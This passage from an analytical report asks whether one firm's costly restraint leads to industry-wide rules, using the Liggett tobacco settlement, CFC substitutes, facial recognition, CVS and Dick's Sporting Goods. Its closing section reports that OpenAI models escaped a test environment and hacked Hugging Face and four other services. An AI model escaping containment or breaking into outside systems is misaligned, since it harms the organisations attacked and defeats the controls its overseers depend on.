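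But the states already had damaging evidence from other sources. In 1994 a professor in San Francisco received a box of internal papers that a paralegal had taken from the files of Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker. The papers showed that the company had known nicotine was addictive, although the heads of the leading tobacco companies had just sworn to Congress that they did not believe it was. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former research chief, testified for Mississippi in November 1995. In August 1996 a Florida jury awarded a smoker $750,000 in the first trial to admit the Brown & Williamson papers. Liggett did not agree to hand over its own documents until seven months later.

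The collapse of the industry's united front and the prospect of further disclosures probably mattered more than anything the plaintiffs had read by the time the 1997 talks became public. Goldstone had spoken of a resolution a year before Liggett promised to surrender its privileged papers, and the companies were still fighting over those papers when news of the talks came out. Several legal and industry experts told The New York Times in March 1997 that they expected Liggett's settlement to have little effect on the lawsuits, partly because so many damaging documents were already public. They appear to have underestimated the settlement, though their argument applies more to the documents than to Liggett's defection.

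The approaching trials also put pressure on the other companies. Mississippi was preparing to go to court in June 1997, the month they agreed to the national settlement. Liggett probably brought the negotiations forward and strengthened the states' position in them. Dahiya and Yermack go further, saying Liggett "appeared to force" the others to negotiate, but those companies seem unlikely to have fought 39 states indefinitely even if Liggett had stayed loyal.

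### A failed law and a binding contract

The June 1997 proposal needed an act of Congress because it would have protected the companies from future lawsuits by banning class actions and capping total awards to individual smokers at $5 billion a year. Senator John McCain's bill made the terms much harsher, raising the payments to $516 billion and tightening the marketing limits. RJR Nabisco abandoned the deal on 8 April 1998, other companies followed, and the Senate shelved the bill in June.

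The lawsuits continued, however. In May the companies settled with Minnesota for $6.5 billion, and in July smokers seeking $100 billion went to trial in Florida. On 20 November 1998 the industry reached a new agreement with the 46 states that had not already settled. CNN Money's *Tobacco a done deal* (1998) reported that Philip Morris, RJR Nabisco, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard took part, as did Liggett.

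The companies promised $206 billion over 25 years but did not get the protection from smokers' lawsuits that they had wanted in 1997. Under the *Master Settlement Agreement*, they also had to stop:

- targeting young people and using cartoons in advertising
- advertising outdoors and on public transport
- selling merchandise that carried cigarette brand names
- agreeing among themselves to suppress research.

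The 1998 settlement also limited the tobacco companies' lobbying, gave the public access to their documents and dissolved the Tobacco Institute, the trade association that had helped coordinate the industry's legal strategy. The settlement was a contract between the states and the companies, so it took effect without a vote in Congress.

A company that did not sign the agreement could have avoided the payments and sold cheaper cigarettes. The states dealt with this by passing escrow laws based on a model statute attached to the agreement. These laws require non-signing manufacturers to deposit money for every cigarette they sell, in case the state later wins a judgment against them. If the state has not won one after 25 years, the manufacturer gets the money back. The states had a financial reason to pass and enforce these laws, because their own payments could otherwise fall if signers lost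 customers to non-signers.

Federal regulation took much longer. The FDA had proposed rules on marketing to minors in 1995, but in 2000 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given the agency authority over tobacco. Congress granted that authority in 2009, eleven years after the Master Settlement Agreement and thirteen years after Liggett first broke with the rest of the industry.

### What Liggett gained by settling first

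By the autumn of 1998, Liggett's earlier settlements had become a problem for the other companies because they let Liggett pay less per pack and follow looser marketing rules. Liggett could also have merged with a larger company and extended these advantages to a much bigger share of the market. The attorneys general refused to complete an industry-wide settlement until Liggett gave up these advantages.

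Philip Morris paid Brooke Group $300 million for three Liggett brands that had 0.18 percent of the market and annual sales of $60 million. Dahiya and Yermack regard the payment mainly as the price of LeBow's signature, since the brands' cash flow was far too small to justify that amount.

The Master Settlement Agreement also exempted Liggett from payments as long as its market share stayed below 1.67 percent. The other companies paid an estimated 40 cents a pack, so the exemption could have been worth $100 million a year to Brooke Group, seven times what the whole company had earned in 1995. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that a first mover will seek this kind of cost advantage.

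Other small makers that joined the agreement promptly also received exemptions based on their past sales, so Liggett's exemption was not purely a reward for defecting. Congress had considered a more generous exemption in McCain's bill, which would have taxed cigarettes at $1.10 a pack but exempted companies with less than 3 percent of the market. That exemption might have brought Brooke Group $600 million a year. Dahiya and Yermack think legislators meant it as a reward for LeBow, who was lobbying Congress for special treatment.

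Dahiya and Yermack estimated who gained and lost by measuring how each company's share price changed from the day before each important event to the day after. They subtracted the change in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to remove general market movements, then multiplied the result by the company's market value. The table compares Brooke Group with Philip Morris, RJR Nabisco and Loews, which owned Lorillard.

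| Event | Brooke Group | Other three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Liggett settles with 22 states, March 1997 | Up 20 percent, or $16 million | Down 6 percent, or $12.0 billion |
| Companies announce national settlement, June 1997 | Down 10 percent, or $8 million | Down 3 percent, or $5.2 billion |
| Senate committee approves McCain's bill, April 1998 | Down 6 percent, or $14 million | Down 7 percent, or $8.1 billion |
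| Companies and 46 states settle, November 1998 | Up 70 percent, or $96 million | Up 2 percent, or $2.8 billion |

In March 1997 the other companies' shareholders lost about $750 for every dollar that Brooke Group's shareholders gained. The professors conclude that most of the lost value went to legal claimants, mainly the state governments, and very little to Brooke Group. A dollar invested in Brooke Group in August 1995 grew to $4.35 by September 1999, compared with $2.28 in the S&P 500 and $1.71 in Philip Morris.

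These figures probably overstate Liggett's role in its competitors' losses. Tobacco shares had already fallen twice on legal news in the week of the 1997 settlement, and investors may have been reacting to several developments at once. Brooke Group's shares were also volatile and seldom traded, so Dahiya and Yermack could not use the standard method of estimating how the shares would normally have moved. The final jump is easier to interpret, because it followed a $300 million payment to a company that had been worth far less.

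### Conscience, debt and RJR Nabisco

LeBow later testified in a federal racketeering case that cigarettes were "very dangerous and addictive" and that he had settled because it was time to do the right thing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CEO Testifies Tobacco Firm Did 'Right Thing'*. But in a 1993 deposition, he had said he did not believe tobacco was addictive and did not know whether smoking caused lung cancer. His statements in 1996 were mostly about money, though he could have changed his mind about smoking in the three years since the deposition.

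At the time of the first settlement, LeBow was trying to win control of RJR Nabisco's board. RJR Nabisco sold both food and cigarettes, and analysts thought its shares were cheap because smokers might win damages large enough to wipe out the value of the food business. LeBow and the investor Carl Icahn had bought almost 5 percent of the company and wanted it to separate the two businesses. The states and the Castano plaintiffs promised not to seek a court order against the separation if LeBow's candidates won.

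The settlements also allowed one company that merged with Liggett to share their terms if it had no more than 30 percent of the market, and RJR Nabisco had 28 percent. LeBow told RJR Nabisco's shareholders that joining the settlement with the states would cost the company "only a little more than a penny a pack". He failed to persuade them and conceded defeat on 17 April 1996.

The bid for RJR Nabisco is a weaker explanation for the 1997 settlement, because it had failed eleven months earlier. The other companies claimed that LeBow was still looking for someone to take over Liggett, though the Los Angeles Times noted that the new agreement offered limited benefits to a merger partner. According to Frontline, LeBow was again worried about Liggett's survival and wanted protection from lawsuits by individual smokers, while the states wanted admissions and documents. On this account, his admission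 that smoking causes cancer was part of what he gave the states in exchange for a settlement. Representative Henry Waxman, who had questioned the tobacco executives in 1994, gave LeBow credit but said he was acting in his own interest.

LeBow's financial interests are enough to explain both settlements, but he may also have believed what he said in court. Liggett's parent did try to sell a cigarette with fewer carcinogens and another with almost no nicotine, though neither succeeded.

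Of the five cases, Liggett's fits the idea of self-restraint least well, because the company accepted some limits on marketing but never stopped making cigarettes. Its exemption helped it sell more of them cheaply. Vector Group's *10-K*, the annual report of Liggett's renamed parent, listed this cost advantage as part of the company's strategy for 2016. By late 2023 Vector's cigarettes had 5.8 percent of the American retail market (Vector Group (2024)), roughly three times Liggett's share when it broke with the industry.

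At the racketeering trial, a government lawyer asked LeBow why Liggett still sold "light" cigarettes, which smokers might wrongly think were safer. "One company can't stop selling light cigarettes," he replied. "You'd have to ban every company."

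## Whether a ready substitute is necessary

The 1998 tobacco settlement left cigarettes on sale, whereas the London amendments required companies to stop making CFCs. One possible reason is that people could keep food cold without CFCs, while smokers had nothing comparable to switch to. On this view, a firm's restraint leads to an industry-wide rule only if customers can meet the same need another way.

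How demanding this condition is depends on what counts as a ready substitute. A substitute may have reached any of four stages:

- It is known if specialists can name something that should do the job.
- It is tested if they have shown that it works, that it is safe enough and that a factory could make it.
- It is on sale if customers can buy as much as they need.
- It is affordable if customers can pay for it and stay in business.

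A substitute can be closer to ready for one use than for another. A rule can also make a substitute affordable. DuPont's substitutes, for example, could compete only once governments limited CFCs. A regulator that waited for every substitute to become affordable before acting might wait indefinitely.

### CFC substitutes before the phase-out

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. To replace them, chemists looked for similar molecules with less chlorine or none. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32, one of a group of chlorine-free chemicals called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Ted Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of ozone protection, told Grist, an environmental magazine, that any competent chemist could have listed a couple of dozen plausible alternatives as soon as CFCs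 came under suspicion in 1974.

Over the next few years, laboratories at DuPont, ICI and other producers worked out possible ways to make these chemicals and began to measure their properties. Falkner reports that DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. Smith (1998), an analysis of the company's ethics, puts the figure at $3–4 million a year, or no more than about $24 million from 1974 to 1979. Both figures can be right only if they measure different things.

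DuPont reported in 1979, according to Parson's summary, that substitutes were possible in principle, but that every one had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would need ten years of research. The threat of wider American regulation then faded, and within a year DuPont and the other producers stopped researching substitutes, because customers would not pay more while CFCs remained on sale.

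In mid-1986 EPA asked DuPont to present what it knew about substitutes. The company had done no more research, Parson says, so the substitutes were no closer to market and it repeated its message of 1979. In 1979 most people had taken this message to mean that replacing CFCs would be very hard. But in 1986, with some encouragement from environmental groups and EPA officials, they took it to mean that several years of work and a higher price would probably be enough.

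DuPont cautiously revived its research that year. Smith found that, relative to sales, its spending on substitutes stayed below half the company's average research spending until 1988, when spending on substitutes rose to over $30 million.

By then the likely price of substitutes looked less prohibitive. In 1987 an EPA team of international experts estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), an account by participants in the phase-out. CFCs sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, so substitutes would have cost roughly $4 to $9. Many manufacturers could afford that because CFCs made up so little of the cost of their products. If a $500 refrigerator contained a kilogram of CFCs at $1.50, a substitute at five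 times the price would add $6, just over 1 percent. Owners of existing equipment had more reason to worry, since a new chemical might not work in it.

Producers still had to find out whether the substitutes were safe. In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen of them helped found two joint programmes, one to test toxicity and one to study environmental effects. They shared this work while racing each other to bring the substitutes to market. In 1988, commercial production of HFC-134a, the leading replacement for CFC-12 in refrigerators, was not expected before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990, several months ahead of ICI. By 1993, according to Smith, DuPont had invested more than $500 million in substitutes and was making them at eight plants.

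The table compares the progress of these new refrigerants with the main decisions about CFCs.

| Date | Decision | Stage of the new refrigerants |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | EPA proposes limits beyond aerosols | Known, with some early tests |
| September 1987 | Governments agree to a 50 percent cut | Known, with research resuming |
| March 1988 | DuPont pledges to stop making CFCs | Known, with joint safety tests just beginning |
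| June 1990 | Governments agree to a total phase-out | Partly tested, with DuPont due to start commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of the year |

Governments therefore agreed to eliminate CFCs when the most important new refrigerant had, at best, only just gone on sale. Falkner cites figures showing that refrigeration and air-conditioning companies' use of ozone-depleting chemicals was still rising, from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990.

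Other CFC users had easier choices. Companies could replace many aerosols with pump sprays, and they could save a good deal of CFCs by recycling them or using them more efficiently (Dugoua 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*). HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production, and in 1988 the Food and Drug Administration approved it for foam food packaging. So companies could make part of the 50 percent cut with methods they already had, but a total phase-out required new ones.

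### Research after the Montreal Protocol

If companies had already solved these problems by 1987, they would have had little left to invent. Dugoua's 2025 study in the Review of Economics and Statistics was the first to test this quantitatively. It tracks 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Dugoua searched American patents and scientific articles for every English name of each molecule, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the 14.

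Mentions rose sharply after 1987, but chemical research in general might have been growing. Dugoua therefore compared the 14 molecules with 28 others from a list of hazardous air pollutants, which includes benzene and formaldehyde. The chemicals on the list have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Dugoua chose the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987, then measured how much more the counts for CFC substitutes rose afterwards.

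In a second method, Dugoua treated the 14 substitutes as a single unit and compared it with a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of hazardous air pollutants that matched the substitutes' record up to 1985. The table gives each method's estimate of the yearly increase in patents from 1988 to 1992 and in articles from 1988 to 1995.

| Method | Extra patents per year | Extra articles per year |
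|---|---|---|
| 14 substitutes compared with 28 other molecules | 21 per substitute, an increase of almost 400 percent | 13 per substitute, an increase of 576 percent |
| All substitutes together compared with a synthetic control | 84 in total, an increase of about 135 percent | 49 in total, an increase of about 177 percent |

The first method counts a patent once for every substitute it names, and about four in ten patents name more than one. The second counts each patent once, so its lower estimate of the total is probably more reliable.

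The increase remained when Dugoua adjusted for the documents' subjects, weighted documents by how often they were cited, or weighted them by how often they mentioned a substitute. Dugoua also ran the synthetic control method on each comparison chemical as if the treaty had applied to it. Few of these placebo tests produced an effect as large as the real one.

Dugoua found that patenting of substitutes climbed gradually after governments signed the treaty in 1987, with no sudden jump in the first months, even at DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies. Companies that had kept earlier discoveries secret until a treaty made them valuable would have had good reason to file immediately, before a competitor could. DuPont and Allied did apply within weeks for some patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on certain technologies. But 87 percent of the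 firms that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before, and these newcomers received 43 percent of the patents.

Consumer pressure does not seem to explain the increase either. Six of the substitutes had only industrial uses that the public would never see, yet patents rose sharply for almost all of these six.

Dugoua concludes that the treaty caused most of this innovation. There is strong evidence that most of it came after 1987, but it is harder to credit the treaty alone. The Ozone Trends Panel's report and DuPont's pledge came in March 1988, before the rise in patents became statistically significant in 1989. Both gave companies a reason to work on CFC substitutes but not on the comparison chemicals, so the study can't separate their effects from the treaty's. Its estimates also include the effects of the later amendments and the national laws that carried them out. And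 some of the early patents may have come from research that DuPont resumed in 1986, when a treaty was only a prospect. The study is better evidence that regulation in general, including regulation companies only expected, led them to develop substitutes.

### Were substitutes already available?

Many people have said that before the treaty, substitutes for CFCs already existed or industry had made a breakthrough. Dugoua cites the economist Geoffrey Heal as one source of this account and quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives". A well-known economic model by Scott Barrett lends the account some support. In the model, many countries join an environmental agreement only when pollution is cheap to cut, in which case they would have cut most of it anyway.

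Maxwell and Briscoe make the narrower claim that DuPont had identified promising chemicals but made only limited progress in developing them. That claim is compatible with what Dugoua found.

Parson calls the idea that substitutes were readily available simply erroneous. He says nobody had made a major breakthrough in any important use of CFCs by March 1988. Many smaller advances followed over the next few years, each for a particular chemical in a particular use. He traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, a competitor. They had no direct knowledge of DuPont's laboratories, so their suspicion is weak evidence.

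Sunstein and others who share his view are right that the molecules were known and that some users could switch easily, but they have not shown that anyone could supply a tested replacement for CFC-12 in 1987. Dugoua and Parson have shown that the decisive work came later. That does not show that governments would have agreed to the cuts if they had expected the work to fail, and Dugoua in fact thinks the 1987 targets reflected what industry considered feasible with enough investment.

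According to Dugoua, this modest first target made a stricter one possible. Suppose governments will accept a cost of up to 5 per unit of CFCs eliminated. The first half costs 3 per unit to eliminate and the second half costs 8, so they agree to eliminate only the first half. If companies' research to meet this target lowers the cost of the second half to 4 per unit, governments will agree to eliminate the rest. The first agreement has to be binding, because a company that expects its competitors to keep selling cheap CFCs has little reason to invest in a more expensive alternative. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made such competition less likely.

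Officials could also be right that customers would manage without CFCs but wrong about how they would do it. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 only about 15 percent of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to HFCs and similar fluorinated chemicals. For the other 85 percent, users had adopted different technology, prevented leaks, or given up products they did not need. The molecules in Dugoua's study therefore account for only part of what replaced CFCs.

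Phasing out halons, a group of ozone-depleting chemicals used to put out fires, hardly required a new chemical at first. Industrialised countries ended production by 1993, long before replacements were fully on the market (Gareau, 2010, *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*). Owners had large stocks and had been releasing far more halon than they needed to fight fires, so they could make the stocks last by wasting less.

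### Methyl bromide

Gareau's main subject is methyl bromide, another ozone-depleting chemical regulated under the Montreal Protocol. Farmers used it to sterilise soil, especially before planting strawberries and tomatoes. In 1997 governments agreed that industrialised countries would phase it out by 2005. The next year the treaty's expert committee reported alternatives for 95 percent of methyl bromide's uses. By that measure, its substitutes were further along than the new refrigerants had been when governments first agreed to cut CFCs.

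The phase-out nevertheless ran years behind schedule, because governments could grant exemptions on easy terms. A use of CFCs qualified for an exemption only if it was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a government only had to find that losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption". In 2005, after threatening to leave the treaty, the United States obtained exemptions to use almost 10,000 tonnes on strawberries and tomatoes. Its exemptions still exceeded 5,000 tonnes in 2007, and by 2009 they made up over 90 percent of the world's total.

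Substitutes for methyl bromide were known and tested for most uses, but people disputed whether they were affordable. American growers said the substitutes would cost them too much. Economists whose work the California Strawberry Commission helped fund found that some growers would suffer and that competitors elsewhere would gain market share. Another study found that growers would ultimately bear only a fraction of the costs claimed in the American request. Experts on the treaty's committee also disagreed, and some said no alternative existed for use on strawberries.

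Unlike DuPont, the companies that made methyl bromide had no replacement to sell, so they had no reason to settle the dispute in the substitutes' favour. Some of their representatives sat on the committee. Gareau concludes that the CFC phase-out succeeded largely because the biggest producers could profit from it.

This is a plausible explanation, but the two chemicals differed in other ways. The growers had foreign competitors and strong political support, and how well alternatives worked could depend on local conditions. No major producer gave up methyl bromide first, so its history doesn't show whether one company's restraint would have helped. The exemptions delayed the phase-out but didn't stop it. The United States had used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, five times its 2007 exemptions, although the 1991 figure may include quarantine treatments, which the treaty didn't restrict.

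### The other four cases

Tamper-resistant packaging had reached all four stages by 1982. Caplets were just as ready in 1986, yet regulators did not ban capsules.

In 1990, canners could buy tuna caught without netting dolphins at a price they could afford. Many San Diego boat owners had no affordable way to catch such tuna, but the canners and Congress acted without waiting for them to find one.

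Substitutes for PFOS were at different stages for different uses. 3M was still seeking approval for some substitutes after it announced its exit from PFOS, and EPA exempted a few uses that had no substitute.

Liggett offered smokers no substitute for cigarettes, and the Master Settlement Agreement did not need one because it did not take cigarettes away.

The condition therefore matters mainly for rules that remove a product, and even then a substitute does not have to be ready. For CFCs, it was enough that the substitute molecules were known and that officials had good reason to expect companies to develop them in time. DuPont's pledge strengthened that expectation, and the treaty gave companies a decade to finish development. Without that expectation, governments would probably have settled for a smaller cut or allowed many more exemptions. This conclusion rests heavily on CFCs, the only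 one of the five cases in which governments agreed to eliminate a product while companies were still developing replacements for some of its most important uses.

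## Whether the restraint caused the rule

People remember the five cases because rules followed, so the cases cannot show how often restraint leads to a rule, a problem statisticians call selection on the outcome. Five rules from 8 attempts at costly self-restraint would mean that a rule usually follows, while five from 100 would mean that one rarely follows. The total number of attempts is hard to find because failed ones attract less attention.

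Even a complete count of industries where a rule followed one firm's restraint would need to be compared with similar industries where no firm restrained itself. Suppose regulators imposed a rule in 5 of 100 industries with such restraint and in 50 of 1,000 similar industries without it. The rate would be 5 percent in both groups, so the restraint would have made no difference.

### Four tests of influence

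Evidence from within each case can partly make up for the missing count. A firm probably had less influence if a rule was already in progress when it acted, or if something else, such as a set of deaths, prompted both the firm and the regulator to act. The firm probably had more influence if officials cited its action or the rule copied it.

| First mover | Rule already in progress? | Common shock? | Did officials cite the firm's action? | Did the rule copy it? |
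|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson (1982) | Only locally | Yes, the poisonings | No, the FDA cited the deaths | No, the firm recalled capsules and the rule covered packaging |
| DuPont | Yes, a 50 percent cut, with stricter bills in Congress | Yes, the Ozone Trends Panel's report | Yes, the head of EPA did | Yes, a total phase-out |
| StarKist | Yes, a labelling bill | Yes, the film of dying dolphins and the boycott | Unclear | Partly, the same standard but only for labelled tuna |
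| Liggett | Yes, lawsuits by states | Yes, leaked documents and the growing risk in court | Yes, attorneys general expected its evidence to help them | Partly, with far larger payments |
| 3M | No, though EPA was pressing the company | Yes, the blood and rat studies | Yes, EPA relied on the phase-out | Yes, for the chemicals 3M gave up |

None of these tests is decisive. Restraint can speed up a bill that is already moving, and officials may praise a firm out of politeness. Every case includes a common shock, which is unsurprising because firms seldom give up profits without one.

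3M has the strongest claim to have influenced a rule, because EPA's legal argument depended on 3M's exit. DuPont and Liggett probably sped up changes that were already under way. StarKist probably affected what the law required more than whether Congress passed it. The Tylenol recall has the weakest claim to have influenced a rule.

### Facial recognition

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies restricted their sales of facial recognition software. Studies had found that such software made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition, as Meyer (2020) reported in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year,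 saying it hoped this would give Congress time to write rules. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised not to sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it.

The companies gave up little. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police without new regulations* (2020) reported that Microsoft had no American police departments as customers. An analyst at the research firm Gartner said in CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020) that the three companies were "not very significant players in the product market". Amazon's suspension also seems to have had gaps. Computer Weekly reported that in January 2024 journalists found a Justice Department inventory that listed the FBI as a user of Rekognition.

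Five competitors, Clearview AI, NEC, Cognitec and two smaller companies, told CNN or announced publicly that they would continue to work with police. The Gartner analyst called facial recognition "their bread and butter" and expected the larger companies' decisions to do little to reduce police use. In 2020, more than 600 law enforcement agencies could search Clearview's database of 3 billion images. By September 2025 the database held over 50 billion, and the investigative branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement had signed a $9.2 million contract to use it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

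Some observers expected a federal law. The day after Smith's announcement, The Next Web published *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020), and MIT Technology Review later published *We could see federal regulation on face recognition as early as next week* (2021). The month the second article appeared, Amazon extended its suspension until further notice, and The Hill's *Amazon extends facial recognition moratorium for police* noted that no federal proposal had made meaningful progress. Democrats in Congress proposed a moratorium on federal use in June 2020. They introduced a new version in September 2026, but it had not advanced any further, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*.

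States did pass laws limiting police use of facial recognition. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counts five states with such limits by 2019, a dozen in 2022 and fifteen by the end of 2024. These limits affect every company that sells the technology to police, so they work as industry-wide rules within each state.

The companies probably deserve little credit for the limits on police use of facial recognition. Tracol (2025), *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, counts eight cities that had banned or suspended police use before IBM's letter, starting with San Francisco in May 2019. The number of states with limits grew by about two a year between 2017 and 2019, and only slightly faster over the next three years. The state laws did become stricter. In 2019 all five states with limits only prohibited police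 from combining facial recognition with body cameras, but by 2022 most states with limits went further. Either the protests or the companies' withdrawal could have caused this. When Jackson, Mississippi, banned police use in August 2020, its council cited the technology's errors and the bans in San Francisco, Somerville and Oakland.

Some limits did not last. California let its ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expire in January 2023. Virginia replaced a 2021 ban with guidelines that allow broad police use, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*. Tracol attributes such reversals to rising violent crime.

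### CVS and tobacco

In February 2014 the drugstore chain CVS announced that it would stop selling tobacco at its more than 7,600 stores, and it stopped in September, a month early. Felberbaum (2014) reported in *CVS Caremark plans to stop tobacco products sales* that the decision would cost about $2 billion a year in revenue but leave the company's 2014 earnings forecast unchanged. PBS cites Forbes, which put the lost sales at 1.6 percent of revenue and the cost at 17 cents a share each year.

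CVS expected to make up the lost profit elsewhere. Its chief medical officer thought dropping tobacco would help it make deals with physicians. Total revenue rose 9.9 percent in 2014, to $139.4 billion, according to Sustainable Brands' *CVS Health Hits Record Sales After Knocking Out Tobacco*. But CVS sold tobacco for eight months of that year, so the figure does not reflect the full loss.

CVS was the first major drugstore chain to stop selling cigarettes, though other retailers had done so earlier. Target stopped in 1996 and the supermarket chain Wegmans in 2008, according to Lincoln Daily News' *CVS to become first major U.S. drugstore to drop cigarettes*. Walgreens, CVS's main competitor, kept selling them. In its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2014), the White House praised CVS and hoped that others in the industry would follow.

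No federal rule required other pharmacies to follow CVS and stop selling tobacco. The 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco bars the agency from banning face-to-face sales by one category of shop, so the FDA could not have extended CVS's policy to all pharmacies. The idea did not come from CVS, since San Francisco had banned tobacco sales in pharmacies in 2008. Massachusetts did the same in 2018 and New York State in 2020. CVS may have made the state laws easier to pass, because it no longer had tobacco sales to protect.

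CVS's own researchers estimated in 2015 that its exit from tobacco had reduced sales of cigarette packs by about 1 percent over eight months in states where it had a large share of the pharmacy market. CVS had an interest in finding an effect, but one this small is plausible because most smokers could easily buy cigarettes elsewhere.

### Dick's Sporting Goods and assault-style rifles

On 28 February 2018, two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods stopped selling assault-style rifles. It also stopped selling any gun to people under 21, as Jenkins (2018) reported in *Dick’s Sporting Goods Won’t Sell Assault-Style Rifles in Wake of Florida High School Shooting*. Its main stores had already dropped these rifles after the Sandy Hook school shooting. The 2018 decision extended that policy to its Field & Stream stores, according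 to WHYY's *Dick’s Sporting Goods ends sale of assault-style rifles, citing Florida shooting*.

Estimates of the cost to Dick's Sporting Goods range from $150 million to about $300 million. Wahba (2019), in *How Dick's sporting goods is building a post-gun future*, puts it at about $300 million in lost sales in 2018, as customers moved to Cabela's, Bass Pro and local dealers. The chief executive, Ed Stack, put it at about $250 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dick's Sporting Goods CEO says overhauled gun policies cost the company* (2019). TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, cites a Bloomberg figure of $150 million, or 1.7 percent of annual revenue.

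That percentage implies revenue of about $8.8 billion. Sales at established stores fell 3.1 percent that year, or roughly $270 million if the same decline applied to all revenue. The two higher estimates would mean that the gun policy caused most or all of the decline. They could still be right, particularly if sales would otherwise have grown. More than 60 employees also resigned, and Dick's destroyed about $5 million worth of rifles instead of returning them to the manufacturers.

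Some retailers later adopted their own limits. Walmart, for example, stopped selling ammunition for military-style weapons after shootings at its stores in 2019. But other dealers still sold the rifles that Dick's had dropped, so the sales it lost do not show that people bought fewer guns overall.

Florida raised its minimum age for buying rifles and shotguns to 21 on 9 March 2018, nine days after Dick's announced the same limit. The Parkland shooting explains the match much better than Dick's influence does. Stack also wanted a ban on assault-style rifles, which Congress has not passed. In 2022, after another school shooting, Congress passed a narrower law that required extra checks on buyers under 21. Illinois and Washington banned sales of assault-style rifles in 2023, but several states had done so long before Dick's acted.

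### Why matching federal rules did not follow

Competitors kept selling in all three cases, but this alone does not explain the lack of federal rules, because DuPont's competitors also kept making CFCs at first and Liggett's competitors fought the company in court. DuPont and Liggett, however, gave officials something they needed. DuPont's pledge gave them reason to believe that a phase-out could work, and Liggett gave states evidence they could use in court. CVS showed that a pharmacy could do without cigarettes, which few people can have doubted. IBM's exit did not show how police could manage without facial recognition, since they could buy it from another company.

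No federal agency could easily turn these firms' decisions on facial recognition into a rule. By contrast, existing law let the FDA require sealed medicine packages and the EPA restrict chemicals that companies had abandoned. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies over facial recognition, but Tracol notes that other bodies oversee its use by federal police. Smith said that companies could not solve the problem alone and that Congress had to act. Congress did act in StarKist's case, but it was already holding hearings on a bill.

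Organised opponents also remained in place after Dick's and IBM made their decisions, whereas DuPont had weakened the opposition to CFC limits by changing sides. The National Rifle Association, which lobbies for gun owners, did not depend on Dick's and publicly criticised its decision. Police departments wanted to keep facial recognition, and the companies that specialised in it had more to lose from a ban than IBM did.

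Partisan division is another obstacle in Congress. The lawmakers who announced the 2026 moratorium bill were all Democrats, and Republican lawmakers criticised Stack. But Maine's legislature unanimously passed strict limits on facial recognition after the bill's sponsor negotiated with civil liberties advocates and the state police, according to the ACLU of Maine. Partisan division may therefore be a greater obstacle to a federal moratorium than to other kinds of limits.

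These obstacles tend to occur together, so three cases cannot show which matters most. They also cannot establish a success rate. Adding the 1986 capsule withdrawal gives four failures against five successes, but those four are also well known, and the count omits more obscure failures.

### Speeding up or shaping a rule

A firm's restraint can matter even if it could not have produced a rule alone. Suppose a rule has a 10 percent chance of passing each year, and one firm's restraint doubles that to 20 percent. The average wait falls from ten years to five, and the chance that no rule passes within six years falls from 53 percent to 26 percent. The lack of a federal facial recognition law six years after the companies acted is therefore only moderate evidence against an effect of this size. A few months without a rule after one of the AI pauses of 2026 would be much weaker evidence.

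Restraint can also influence what a rule contains, as 3M's phase-out plan did. Most state facial recognition laws let police use the technology under certain conditions, which is closer to the regulation Microsoft wanted than to IBM's complete exit. But Microsoft had been asking for regulation since 2018, so any influence it had may have come from its lobbying rather than from its pledge, which lost it no police customers.

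The claim that restraint helps cannot be tested if any later rule counts as a success. Someone could credit CVS with New York's pharmacy law, even though it passed six years later and San Francisco had adopted the same policy first. A fairer test would specify the rule and a deadline in advance. Amazon came close to this in 2020, when it gave Congress a year to regulate facial recognition, and Congress passed no such law in that time.

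## The AI pauses of 2026 and what governments did next

OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed parts of their work several times in 2026, mostly after their models broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies asked for rules that would bind the whole industry. By early December, Congress had passed no law requiring any developer to pause.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could safely resume.

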